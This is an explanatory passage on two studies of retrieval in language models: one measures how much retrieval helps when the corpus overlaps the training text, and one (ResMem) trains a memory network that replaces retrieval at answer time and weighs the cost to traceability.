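Most systems still combine an ordinary pretrained model with a corpus that overlaps with the model's training text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied what retrieval adds in this case. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters without retrieval, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. At test time, they gave each model five passages per question, from corpora of different sizes.

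Some of these corpora contained new text and others contained text that the model had already trained on. For models with at least 728 million parameters, the familiar text provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of new text. The advantage of new text over familiar text was largest for lightly trained models and shrank towards zero as training increased. So a model can train on a passage and still benefit greatly from having it in the prompt, which suggests that a fact's presence in the training text doesn't mean the weights hold a usable copy.

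To predict the error *L* on an answer, Singh and colleagues fitted the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*, *R*) = *P*(*N*, *D*) − *C* (*N* / 10⁹)^−δ (*D* / 10*N*)^−ζ log(1 + *η* *R* / 10⁹)

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the corpus. *P* is the error without retrieval, and the second term is the reduction in error from retrieval. *C*, δ, ζ and *η* are constants fitted separately for each test. If δ is positive, smaller models benefit more from retrieval, and if ζ is positive, models trained on fewer tokens do. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests.

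The logarithm means that adding tokens helps less as the corpus grows. A corpus with one token per parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest observed benefit, so a model with a billion parameters would gain little more from a corpus larger than a billion tokens.

Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most for small models, but it raised the number of right answers on multiple-choice tests most for larger ones. The two measures can differ because a passage can make both the right answer and a wrong one more probable, and the wrong one can end up more probable than the right one.

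Singh and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which text a model should learn and which it should look up. But they pretrained all their models without retrieval, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval during pretraining, as in REALM, would have left less knowledge in the weights. They also used only one retriever and chose their web text at random, so a small corpus might lack the particular document a user's question depends on.

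### Moving retrieved text back into the weights

Searching a corpus and processing the results makes every answer slower. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this delay by retrieving only during training. Their method, ResMem, turns retrieved passages into weights, which is the opposite of what limited memory models do.

It starts with Mistral-7B, an ordinary model whose weights stay frozen. For each stretch of Wikipedia text, a keyword search finds related passages. The model predicts each next token with these passages in its prompt, and the program saves the 64 most probable tokens. A second network, the memory, then learns to correct the model's predictions so that they come close to the saved ones without the passages. When the system answers a question, it adds the memory's scores *s* to the model's own scores *z*:

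*z*_final = *z* + *γ* *s*

The constant *γ* sets how strongly the memory affects the answer. The memory has 1.54 billion parameters, and the finished system needs no index or search.

On five sets of questions, the average F1 score rose from 32.83 to 34.48. Across 38,627 questions, the memory corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.84 percentage points. The memory did better overall than giving the model keyword search results at question time, but this is a weak comparison because those results lowered the model's combined accuracy on three of the five sets.

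Han and colleagues report that ResMem needs 94.7% less storage than an earlier way of training such memories, which stores a long vector for every token. For a small part of Wikipedia, ResMem takes 32.0 gigabytes instead of 602.0. A keyword index for ordinary retrieval is smaller still, at 16.7 gigabytes for all of English Wikipedia.

The finished system has no list of passages, no retrieval probabilities and no document posterior, so it lacks nearly everything that an inspector could read in REALM or RAG. If the memory makes an answer wrong, nobody can look up the passage responsible. An editor who finds an error in Wikipedia can't correct the system by correcting the text, and would have to retrain the memory or use one of the editing methods that did poorly in Yang and colleagues' tests.

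An inspector can still check whether the memory changed an answer. Setting *γ* to zero switches the memory off and restores the original model, so the two answers can be compared. The comparison doesn't identify the text responsible, and setting *γ* to zero removes everything the memory learned, not just one fact.
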